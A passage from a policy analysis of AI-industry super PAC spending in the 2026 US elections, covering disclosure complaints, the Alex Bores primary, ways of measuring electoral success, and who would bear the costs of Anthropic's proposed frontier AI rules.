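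Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on May 5, 2026. Federal law requires a political committee to disclose who receives its money and for what purpose. The group argues that the two companies are shells that pass the money on to the real advertising firms and consultants. If so, the committees should have named those firms.

The evidence is circumstantial but quite strong. Both companies give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. No other federal committee has reported paying Summit Ridge, and its only other known client is the network's own committee in Florida. Yet American Mission reported paying this new company for producing and placing television and digital advertisements, sending text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Media companies don't normally provide banking for their clients, so the banking fees look more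 like a bill from someone else.

The legal argument depends on whether the companies are independent businesses. If Lantern really ran Think Big's advertising and hired specialists to help, Think Big could argue that it had named its contractor and didn't have to disclose anything more. A newly formed company can have experienced staff, and a general contractor can sell many services. The companies' bank records and contracts would probably settle the matter, but they aren't public. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal.

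The arrangement hides vendors rather than donors, which matters less to a voter who wants to know who is trying to influence an election. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two innocent-sounding motives. Consultants may not want publicity for working against AI regulation, and since most serve only one party, they may fear that politicians will punish them for joining a network that supports both.

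Still, vendors' names help outsiders notice when a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant, which can be a sign of illegal coordination. They would also show whether any of the money reached firms that belong to the network's leaders, such as Moffatt's Targeted Victory. There is no public evidence that it did, but the current filings cannot rule it out.

The FEC has been unable to act on the complaint because enforcement takes four votes, and the commission has had fewer than four members since the spring of 2025. Only two remain, both Democrats. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on December 2 that a Senate committee had advanced two Republican nominees. If the Senate confirms them, they will inherit more than 300 cases, almost a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. Any one of the four commissioners could still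 block enforcement. The payments began in December 2025, so the commission has time to rule on the complaint, but a ruling is unlikely soon.

Voters can see who funds Leading the Future's super PACs but mostly not whom they pay, while much of the money behind Public First's super PACs is anonymous. Transformer considered Public First the worse of the two. It is right about donors, who matter more than vendors to anyone asking whose interests a campaign serves. But the argument holds only for the super PACs, because Build American AI's donors are just as anonymous as Public First Action's.

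### The case for one national standard

Leading the Future's best argument is that separate state laws regulating the same product would burden startups more than large companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a startup sells an AI tool for sorting job applications, and that studying one state's law and adapting the product to it costs $40,000. Complying with one national law would also cost $40,000, while complying with fifty different state laws would cost $2 million. A large company could easily pay that, but a startup might stop selling in most states or never launch. The extra spending would not make the product safer if the fifty laws had the same purpose and differed only in their details.

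State laws can cause trouble even when they don't contradict each other. A developer that sells one model nationwide will often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because making a separate version for each state would be impractical. Legislators in New York or California would then, in effect, be setting rules for people in Texas who never voted for them. Even someone who likes New York's rules could reasonably object to this, since in a few years the strictest state may have rules they dislike.

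The startup argument is strong against state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or medicine, because thousands of small companies sell products for those uses. Very few startups build frontier models, so the argument is weak against laws on those models. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have left states free to regulate uses, so a startup selling a hiring tool would have gained little from it.

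Competition with China is the network's other main theme. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said at the launch that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with American economic strength and national security. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers and give China an advantage.

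The China argument is more convincing the more a rule slows development. Publishing a safety plan probably takes a few employees some weeks and delays nothing important. A government power to block a dangerous model, which Anthropic now supports, could hold up a release for months, and Chinese developers might catch up if they faced no such delay. Supporters of the power should admit that risk. But a federal agency that blocked a model would cause the same delay as a state agency, so the China argument mostly supports light rules and only partly supports national ones.

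Leading the Future usually argues for a single national standard and light regulation together, although someone could support either without the other. A strong national law, for example, would remove the patchwork of state laws and still impose real duties on developers. Moffatt and Vlasto have said that the framework they want "protects the safety of users, families, and communities", according to Axios, and a later spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, called it "strong". Neither statement commits the network to any particular duty, penalty or power of inspection.

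### Testing the network for corrosive capture

The network's effort would count as corrosive capture, which works by weakening or blocking rules, only if it moved policy away from the public interest. Its donors would clearly gain from lighter rules since, as Rozen notes, federal requirements could reduce AI companies' profits by slowing new models or forcing changes to existing ones. It is harder to tell whether the network wants one good set of rules or as few rules as possible.

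The network's spending is better evidence of this than its statements. According to Citation Needed's figures, virtually all the money the network spent against candidates went to opposing Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. The network might have chosen him even if it only wanted to prevent conflicting laws, because the act was among the most prominent state measures. But singling out the author of a safety law also warns other state and federal legislators not to write one.

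The candidates it supports suggest the same thing, although less clearly. Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, wants federal law to block state AI rules. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, also Republicans, oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. Rozen picked these three from at least 48 races to illustrate a point about Brockman, so they may not be typical. Opposition to "heavy-handed" regulation is also weak evidence of a candidate's position, since hardly anyone campaigns for such rules.

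Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance overstated the case in telling Reuters that the super PAC's "sole purpose was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation". More than three quarters of the network's independent expenditures supported candidates rather than opposing them, and Vlasto says the group endorsed the final version of the RAISE Act. An organisation opposed to all regulation would have had little reason to endorse it, unless the final version was so mild, or so certain to pass, that endorsing it would not hurt the organisation's aims.

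Andreessen Horowitz's support for the ten-year ban on state laws is more damaging to the network's case. A donor who mainly wanted consistent rules could have asked for the national standard first. The firm may have changed its mind since, or hoped the ban would force Congress to act, but its early position fits a goal of fewer rules better than a goal of uniform ones.

A bill that combined strict federal duties with full preemption would be a much better test of Leading the Future's motives. If the group supported the bill, that would be strong evidence that its main concern was the patchwork of state laws. If it spent money against the bill's sponsors, it would find it hard to rebut the charge that it was trying to weaken regulation.

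So far, the network appears to be campaigning more for weak rules than for a single strong set of them. This doesn't prove corrosive capture, because weak rules would serve the public well if the dangers of AI are small or delay would do great harm. Congress also hasn't passed the preemption the network wants, so at the federal level critics could accuse it of attempted capture at most.

### Other industry groups

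Meta has also set up super PACs on the same side as Leading the Future, and they concentrate on state elections. State committees usually report to state authorities, so the federal totals for AI spending leave out much of their spending.

Innovation Council Action is closer to the White House. Taylor Budowich, a longtime adviser to President Trump, leads it, and David Sacks backs it. Axios reported that the group plans to score members of Congress on how far they support Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Like Leading the Future, it wants a single national framework that overrides state laws. It is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors, and outsiders can't check how much money it has.

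The two groups want similar laws but are not natural allies. NBC News, in a report cited in Campaign Legal Center's complaint, described the White House as irked by Leading the Future, which helps both Democrats and Republicans. One group could support a lawmaker who opposes both state AI laws and Trump, while the other could try to defeat that lawmaker.

Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in his role as a government official, but he has since backed Innovation Council Action, a group that uses anonymous money to influence the same legislation. His support for the group doesn't make the accusation false, but he is now involved in AI political spending himself and has as much reason as Anthropic to describe his own side's spending as public-spirited.

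## What the money did in the 2026 elections

The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in Manhattan. Jerry Nadler was leaving New York's 12th District after three decades in Congress, and the district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June 2026 primary was almost certain to replace him. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, was the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act, which would require large AI labs to disclose serious safety incidents and follow safety plans designed to prevent critical harms, according to Fortune's *AI politics breaks into a New York congressional race*. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target within months of its launch.

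### The attacks on Alex Bores

Think Big, the network's Democratic committee, ran the campaign against Bores. An early advertisement attacked the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By January 2026, Bores had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one of its advertisements made false statements about him, and the group had refused to back down, City & State (2026) reported.

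Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race in February. Its spokesperson told The New Republic (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*) that the other side wanted to end Bores's political career in retaliation for the RAISE Act, and that "candidates who champion AI guardrails shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech".

Both committees' spending grew quickly. The table uses figures from Bloomberg Government, two Transformer pages (*Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and *NY House District 12 Primary*) and Citation Needed's trackers.

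| By | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |

Think Big outspent Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) until the last weeks of the race. By June 9, two weeks before the vote, Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported spending about $3.9 million in support of Bores, so it must have spent about $9.3 million, or 70% of its total, in the final two weeks.

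The money became an issue. In a debate in early June, Micah Lasher, another assembly member, said that Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company spending millions to defeat him but not about Anthropic or the cryptocurrency billionaire who were spending to elect him. Jack Schlossberg, a Manhattan Democrat and grandson of President Kennedy, argued that tech companies would welcome the regulation Bores proposed because it would leave them with too much power, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks had earlier made roughly the same accusation against Anthropic.

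Lasher was wrong to say that the companies themselves were paying for the ads, but OpenAI's president had helped fund one side's ads, and Anthropic's chief executive and staff had helped fund the other's.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg got 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul supported Lasher. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, but Lasher had co-sponsored that AI safety law and also supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

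### Which spending total to use

News reports put the AI money in this race at between $21 million and $27 million. They agree that Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores but differ on which groups to count as supporting him.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3 million |
| Citation Needed | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $21.4 million |
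| Stan | $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million |
| City & State | about $8 million | about $18 million | about $26 million |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

Sledge's figure covers only the two networks. It matches the trackers, which record $8.2 million spent against Bores (Citation Needed) and $13.2 million spent for him (Citation Needed's *Public First*). The two higher totals include groups outside the Public First network. City & State adds a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts all the "pro-safety" super PACs.

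The known spending adds up to a similar total. Lasher put the billionaire's spending at $3.5 million. Dream NYC, whose largest early donor was an Anthropic employee, had spent almost $582,000 by June 4, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC*. With Jobs and Democracy PAC's $13.2 million, that makes about $17.3 million, not counting anything the smaller groups spent in the last three weeks.

The figure of about $15 million is harder to explain, because Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, credits all of it to Public First, while Sledge's total leaves only about $13.2 million for that network. The extra $1.8 million probably came from one of the allied groups. The best figures for comparing the networks are $8.2 million and $13.2 million, while about $19 million is better for estimating how much pro-Bores advertising voters saw.

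### Whether the attacks beat Bores or helped him

Bores lost by four points after Think Big spent $8 million attacking him, but his loss is weak evidence that the campaign worked. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into supporting Lasher, Bores's main rival, Rogelberg reported. That brings the spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million for Bores. Because the two sums are so close, we can't tell much from the result about what AI money can do when nobody spends against it.

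Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin also thought it telling that the network did not celebrate when Bores lost.

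The timing offers some support for a backlash. In March, after nearly $2 million in attacks and only about $600,000 in support, Bores led a poll with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. But Public First Action supplied that poll, and both networks claimed at the time that the race was going their way. A little-known candidate can also rise from single digits to 20% by campaigning for several months. After March, Bores had millions of dollars of favourable advertising, so his final 35% can't be attributed to backlash alone.

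The attacks probably made Bores well known early on, which helped him become one of two leading candidates in a crowded field. It is unclear whether they cost him votes in the final weeks. Rogelberg notes that observers expected Lasher to win. Lasher also had the retiring congressman's endorsement, and he could well have finished four points ahead without help from Think Big.

### Other primaries

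The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, so about 42% of it was spent on the Bores race. The rest went to dozens of other races that drew much less attention.

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, who won her primary. Only Bores received more of Public First's spending. In Texas, the network's Republican committee spent $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz.

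Transformer lists wins for Leading the Future's candidates in Texas's 8th and 10th districts. American Mission, the network's Republican committee, bought about $372,000 of airtime for Chris Gober, the winner in the 10th. Its advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The results in Illinois were worse, though not as bad as the headlines implied. Brown (2026) found in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries "lost often", but most of the losses were crypto's. Fairshake alone spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a criminal conviction, who lost to Donna Miller.

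Brown also reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million attacking Jackson, which would make this a second race in which the networks directly opposed each other. That may be a mistake, because Citation Needed's tracker shows no spending by Public First against any Democrat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also said in June that New York was the only race up to then in which both sides had fought.

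The advertising here also seldom mentioned AI. It promised resistance to President Trump and support for liberal policies, while the Texas advertisement promised the opposite. Campaigners on both sides evidently thought AI would not win votes for their candidates. Few voters knew that AI regulation was an issue in the elections, so the results are a poor guide to what they think about it.

### The general election

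After the primaries, the AI networks mostly stayed out of races that either party could win. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, when it reported still having $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny.

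South Carolina's Senate race was the large exception. Two of the network's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, Stan reported; Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Roughly half of that was spent supporting Graham, and most of the rest went to races for safe seats.

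Republicans generally did badly in the elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. Graham's defeat may therefore have had as much to do with her party as with her donors. Still, the $5 million in AI money spent on her behalf gave her opponent a nickname to use against her.

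Some accounts of the election combine AI and crypto spending, which can make the AI networks look more successful than they were. In Nebraska, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million opposing the independent Dan Osborn, who lost to Senator Pete Ricketts. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes crypto's support for Ricketts to his seat on the Senate Banking Committee. The race was crypto's only win in a competitive general election, and it is not evidence of what Leading the Future's money could do.

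Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan. If its cash fell from $34 million to $20 million in a few weeks, some of the money must have gone to things other than general-election campaigns, such as overhead or transfers to state committees. The reports committees had to file by December 3 should show where it went.

Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million on campaigns by late October, according to Citation Needed. Their parent, Public First Action, may still hold tens of millions of dollars, but as a nonprofit it doesn't have to publish its balance until its tax return comes out.

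Even well-placed advertising might not have changed the results in November. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and one more advertisement rarely changes that. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so the finding is less certain for television. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where the candidates share a party and voters have less to go on. If that's right, the networks were sensible to spend most of their money on primaries, and the $5 million in South Carolina was close to a waste.

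### Why a win rate misleads

After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent had backed losing candidates.

An invented example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates in safe seats and four in contested ones.

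| | Races | Spent on each | Total spent | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seats | 40 | $50,000 | $2 million | 40 |
| Contested seats | 4 | $2 million | $8 million | 1 |
| All | 44 | – | $10 million | 41 |

The network's win rate is 41 out of 44, or 93%. But only $4 million of its $10 million, or 40%, supported winners. And if the contested races were coin flips, the same 44 candidates would have won 42 seats on average with no help at all. The network could truthfully advertise a 93% success rate after doing slightly worse than nothing. A fairer measure of its effect would be:

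seats gained by spending = seats won − seats the same candidates would have won without it

Nobody can observe the second number directly, but race ratings give a rough idea of it. White's *Election results* treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. By that standard, a win in a race rated "solid" should add almost nothing to a network's score.

Leading the Future's spending was similarly concentrated. It spent $37.6 million across 50 races, but more than $20 million of that went to eight races, leaving an average of about $410,000 for each of the other 42. A simple win rate would give the Bores race the same weight as any of those 42.

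Weighting by money removes that problem but can also mislead. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* counts money as successful if it supported the winner or opposed the loser. On that basis, the $8.2 million spent against Bores succeeded, while the money spent on Graham and Jackson, about $6.6 million, did not. Up to 82% of Leading the Future's spending could therefore count as successful, depending on how its smaller expenditures turned out. Public First had spent $13.2 million of its $23.3 million on Bores by late October, so its score at that point could be no higher than 43%.

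These scores are almost the reverse of the policy outcome in New York. Leading the Future gets full credit for the race, even though the winner co-sponsored the law it was punishing Bores for. Public First gets no credit, even though the winner shares most of its goals on AI. If the money against Bores were counted as a failure because the winner had backed the same law, Leading the Future's best possible score would fall from 82% to about 61%.

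Scores weighted by money also depend heavily on which party had a good year. Across all outside groups, 44% of general-election money backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics. But the Senate Republicans' main super PAC scored 3%, while WinSenate, a Democratic one, scored 100%. Differences in skill probably don't explain a gap that large. Leading the Future put roughly half its general-election money into one losing Republican, so its score can be at most slightly above the average. Even that would be far better than most Republican groups' scores.

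The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Donors prefer candidates who are likely to win, so this pattern would appear even if the money had no effect.

Spending on safe seats can make sense. A candidate who is sure to win will have a vote in Congress and may remember who helped. White thinks crypto groups use such money partly to reward loyalty. If the aim is to influence someone who will be in office anyway, election results can't show whether the spending worked.

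### What the networks say they achieved

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network, did have a poor election, but it's less clear that Public First had much to do with it. Leading the Future's most expensive defeat came in a race where Public First was not among the main spenders, in a year when Republicans did badly. The candidate Public First spent the most to support had lost in June. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" and had fallen short.

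Before the June vote, the spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC had measured success differently, saying that a crowded primary had become a contest between the author of the RAISE Act and one of its co-sponsors, so an advocate of AI safeguards would win either way. This is a good point about the district, but Lasher supported the act before the network's campaign began, and the network spent money to defeat him.

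Leading the Future has been more guarded. Asked about Bores's defeat, Josh Vlasto did not claim credit. He told Axios that the organisation would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The network had just spent $8 million attacking Bores, who had written AI guardrails himself, so Vlasto's wording suggests that its leaders had noticed opinion moving towards regulation.

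### Whether the money deterred lawmakers

Winning seats may never have been the main purpose. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians" that one would attack anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input and the other would defend them. By this reasoning, even though the winner agreed with Bores, the campaign against him could have been worth its cost if it deterred other lawmakers from pushing for regulation in this way.

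There is a little evidence that the money deterred some politicians. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, reports warnings to Democrats about offending AI donors and quotes the prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". That prediction describes deterrence, but it is about politicians in general and doesn't name a lawmaker who dropped a bill.

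The named examples suggest the opposite. Lasher attacked both AI camps from the stage on the night he won. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign, and won a seat in the state senate. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI there. These cases show that candidates can defy such pressure and still win, at least in Manhattan and Utah. But reporters are more likely to find these cases than those of lawmakers who quietly decide not to write a bill, because those lawmakers leave no record and have no reason to talk to the press.

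Leading the Future's record gives a typical lawmaker only limited reason to fear it. Its spending against anyone other than Bores was negligible, even though Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and was running in the same race. It did not find a new target afterwards. A July snapshot of Citation Needed's tracker shows about $8 million spent against Democrats, and by December the figure had risen only to $8.2 million.

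Suppose that a campaign like the one against Bores would lower a candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points. (The real figure is unknown and could be zero.) A co-sponsor who thinks there is a one in 100 chance of becoming the target loses a tenth of a point on average by supporting a bill, which is negligible. The chief author of the most prominent bill might face a one in two chance and so lose five points, which is enough to matter to someone who wants to go to Congress.

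If the money deterred anyone, it was probably the few people willing to lead on a bill. Losing some of them could hurt AI regulation more than losing many co-sponsors, because someone has to write a bill before others can co-sponsor it. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing state legislators who planned to run for Congress with those who didn't. If only the legislators planning to run became less likely to write AI safety bills after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

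### Whether the money raised AI as an issue

Bot Mutiny reported that Bores believed the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. He had an obvious reason to think so, but others agreed. The Information described his defeat as a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because the network's interest had turned "what should've been a sleepy race into national news". Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told the publication that AI was now a "litmus test" and that candidates for every office would have to explain how they would protect people's jobs.

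Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, Rogelberg reported. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so the public was already wary before most of the super PAC advertising had aired.

The advertisements can't have done much to draw attention to AI, since so many of them avoided the subject. News coverage of the spending is a likelier cause, especially in New York, where reporters had a story about billionaires trying to punish a state legislator. But data centres, electricity bills and fears about jobs were making AI a bigger political issue in places where neither network spent anything. The 41 ballot measures on data centres are the clearest sign, because they concerned local construction rather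 than the federal rules the networks were fighting over.

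## Whether the rules Anthropic pays to promote would favour Anthropic

The charge of regulatory capture depends mainly on the claim that Anthropic's preferred rules would help it at its rivals' expense. Testing that claim requires knowing who would have to follow each rule and what it would cost them.

When Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it listed four priorities: more disclosure by developers about their models, no federal override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. By its second gift, in July, Anthropic was also asking for independent evaluation, security programmes, civil penalties, government power to slow or block dangerous models, and action against rivals that copy a model by distillation.

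Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations by a computer) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, certify each year that they had followed it, and issue a risk report at least every six months. Each would also hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish a review.

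Anthropic is less definite about blocking models and offers lawmakers a range of options. Under one, a government agency could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer or stop it from releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

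| Rule | Who would have to comply | Main cost | Competitors it would hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, reports and model descriptions | Covered developers | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Those that publish little now |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | Covered developers | Specialists and computing time | Mid-sized developers |
| Independent evaluation | Covered developers | Fees, and access for outsiders | Mid-sized developers |
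| Security programme | Covered developers, and evaluators with special access | Staff and equipment, probably the largest item | Mid-sized developers |
| Civil penalties | Covered developers that break the rules | Fines that rise with global revenue | Google and Meta |
| Power to block a model | Covered developers | Late or cancelled releases | Whoever has the riskiest model, and open-weight developers |
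| Export controls | Makers of chips and chip-making machines | Lost sales | Chinese laboratories |
| Measures against distillation | Covered developers would monitor and report it | Small for those reporting | Chinese laboratories and others that copy models |

### Who the thresholds catch

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the Framework's thresholds cover only a small number of companies. These would almost certainly include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most AI start-ups build products on someone else's model and would have no obligations under it.

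Anthropic has made the financial test more generous to small companies over time. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, its 2025 proposal, gave example thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The Framework raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, matching the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have had little reason to support the change.

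The threshold for computing power is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is stricter than the 10²⁶ in the state laws. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10²⁶ by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, while around fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These estimates are probably incomplete, since they would put Anthropic outside the state laws, yet Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains how the company follows the first of those laws. If Anthropic is already covered, lowering the threshold mainly brings in developers that use less computing power than the leaders.

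Even so, the computing threshold does little to protect small companies. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, paired 10²⁶ FLOP with $100 million in computing costs, and 10²⁵ FLOP with $10 million for modified versions of existing models. If those costs are roughly right, a well-funded start-up could exceed the Framework's threshold with one large training run. The exemption for small developers therefore depends almost entirely on the financial test.

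Critics have good reason to worry that this test could change. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense. If an agency adopted such a threshold and dropped the financial test, a company with twenty employees and one very capable model could face all the duties. The safety argument for this would be that a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's, which Newsom gave as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. Whatever Anthropic's motives, lawmakers have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and putting heavier burdens on small companies.

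The state laws also exempt small developers only partly. Under California's law, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have to publish a report on each new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers fairly basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, so it should take little work to write.

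### What compliance might cost

Anthropic gives no estimate of what following the Framework would cost. The figures below are invented, except for the larger developer's revenue of $68 billion, which is what Anthropic would take in over a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The smaller developer's revenue is $510 million, just above the threshold. The larger developer has more models to test and more staff and equipment to secure, so its costs are nearly five times as high.

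| Yearly cost | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for the four dangers | $6 million | $30 million |
| Reports, certification and legal work | $3 million | $6 million |
| Independent evaluator | $3 million | $9 million |
| Security programme | $13 million | $75 million |
| Total | $25 million | $120 million |
| Share of revenue | 4.9% | 0.18% |

Compliance takes about 28 times as large a share of the smaller developer's revenue as of the larger one's. The inputs are guesses, so the exact ratio means little, but the smaller developer would probably bear the heavier burden even if they were somewhat off. The burdens would be equal only if the larger developer spent about $3.3 billion a year on compliance. Critics who say that fixed costs favour incumbents are right about a developer of the smaller size.

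The threshold also makes costs jump suddenly. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would take in $20 million more but owe $25 million in new costs. It might hold back its growth for a while, or sell itself to a larger rival that already had a compliance department. Lawmakers could avoid most of this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises, but the Framework doesn't propose that.

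But revenue can be a misleading measure for companies that spend far more than they earn. If the smaller developer had almost no revenue and spent $1.1 billion a year on research, compliance would take about 2.3% of that budget, which is annoying but unlikely to decide whether the company survives. Some of the spending would also happen without a law, since developers have reason to protect valuable models from theft. Excluding security, the smaller company's compliance cost falls to $12 million, or 2.4% of its $510 million in revenue.

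Evaluators may be scarce as well as expensive. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first for the audits Illinois will require. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Scarcity would raise fees and favour developers that hired auditors early. The Framework's proposals to fund new evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random would reduce this advantage.

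A rule's effect on competition depends on how much extra it costs each developer, and it costs less for a developer that already does what the rule requires. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on their voluntary safety commitments and gave Anthropic a B–, while other leading developers got a C or worse. If those grades are fair, OpenAI and Google would have more new work to do than Anthropic. This is an advantage for Anthropic, but most good safety rules would favour companies that already meet them, as food hygiene laws favour clean restaurants.

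### Fines, blocked models and published weights

Fines are the clearest example of a rule that would favour Anthropic over its largest American rivals. Anthropic wants them to rise with a developer's global revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, Anthropic would pay about $680 million, based on its current pace of revenue. A rival with $400 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising, would pay $4 billion for the same offence, even if its AI business were smaller than Anthropic's. Google and Meta could reasonably ask for fines based on AI revenue alone.

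On the other hand, the existing state fines are almost meaningless to large companies. New York and Illinois cap fines for a repeat violation at $3 million. Anthropic earned that much in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026, while the smaller developer in the example would need about two days. Fines that rise with revenue are therefore easier on small companies than the fixed amounts in current law, and they give large companies a stronger reason to obey.

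A power to block models could well hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. The developer with the most capable model is likely to reach a dangerous threshold first, and a delay gives the others time to catch up. Anthropic has already faced a similar restriction. According to CSIS, the government's export controls of June 2026 barred non-US citizens from using the company's Mythos and Fable models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

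Still, Anthropic might prefer a formal blocking power to the unpredictable one it already faces. Under the Framework, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could quickly challenge a decision in court. These protections would help Anthropic in a dispute with the administration, but OpenAI and Google would get them too.

A power to block models would threaten open-weight developers most. They publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. An evaluator who had to judge whether a model was safe with its safeguards in place would find it much harder to approve an open model than one available only through the developer's own service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their leading models through such services, so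 they would gain from any rule that kept strong open models off the market.

There would be a serious safety reason for such a rule, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is more dangerous if nobody can withdraw it. The rule would also remove a source of cheap competition. Both points would hold whatever Anthropic believed. The financial test would at least exempt most universities and small open-weight companies, though not a company as large as Meta.

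### Export controls and distillation

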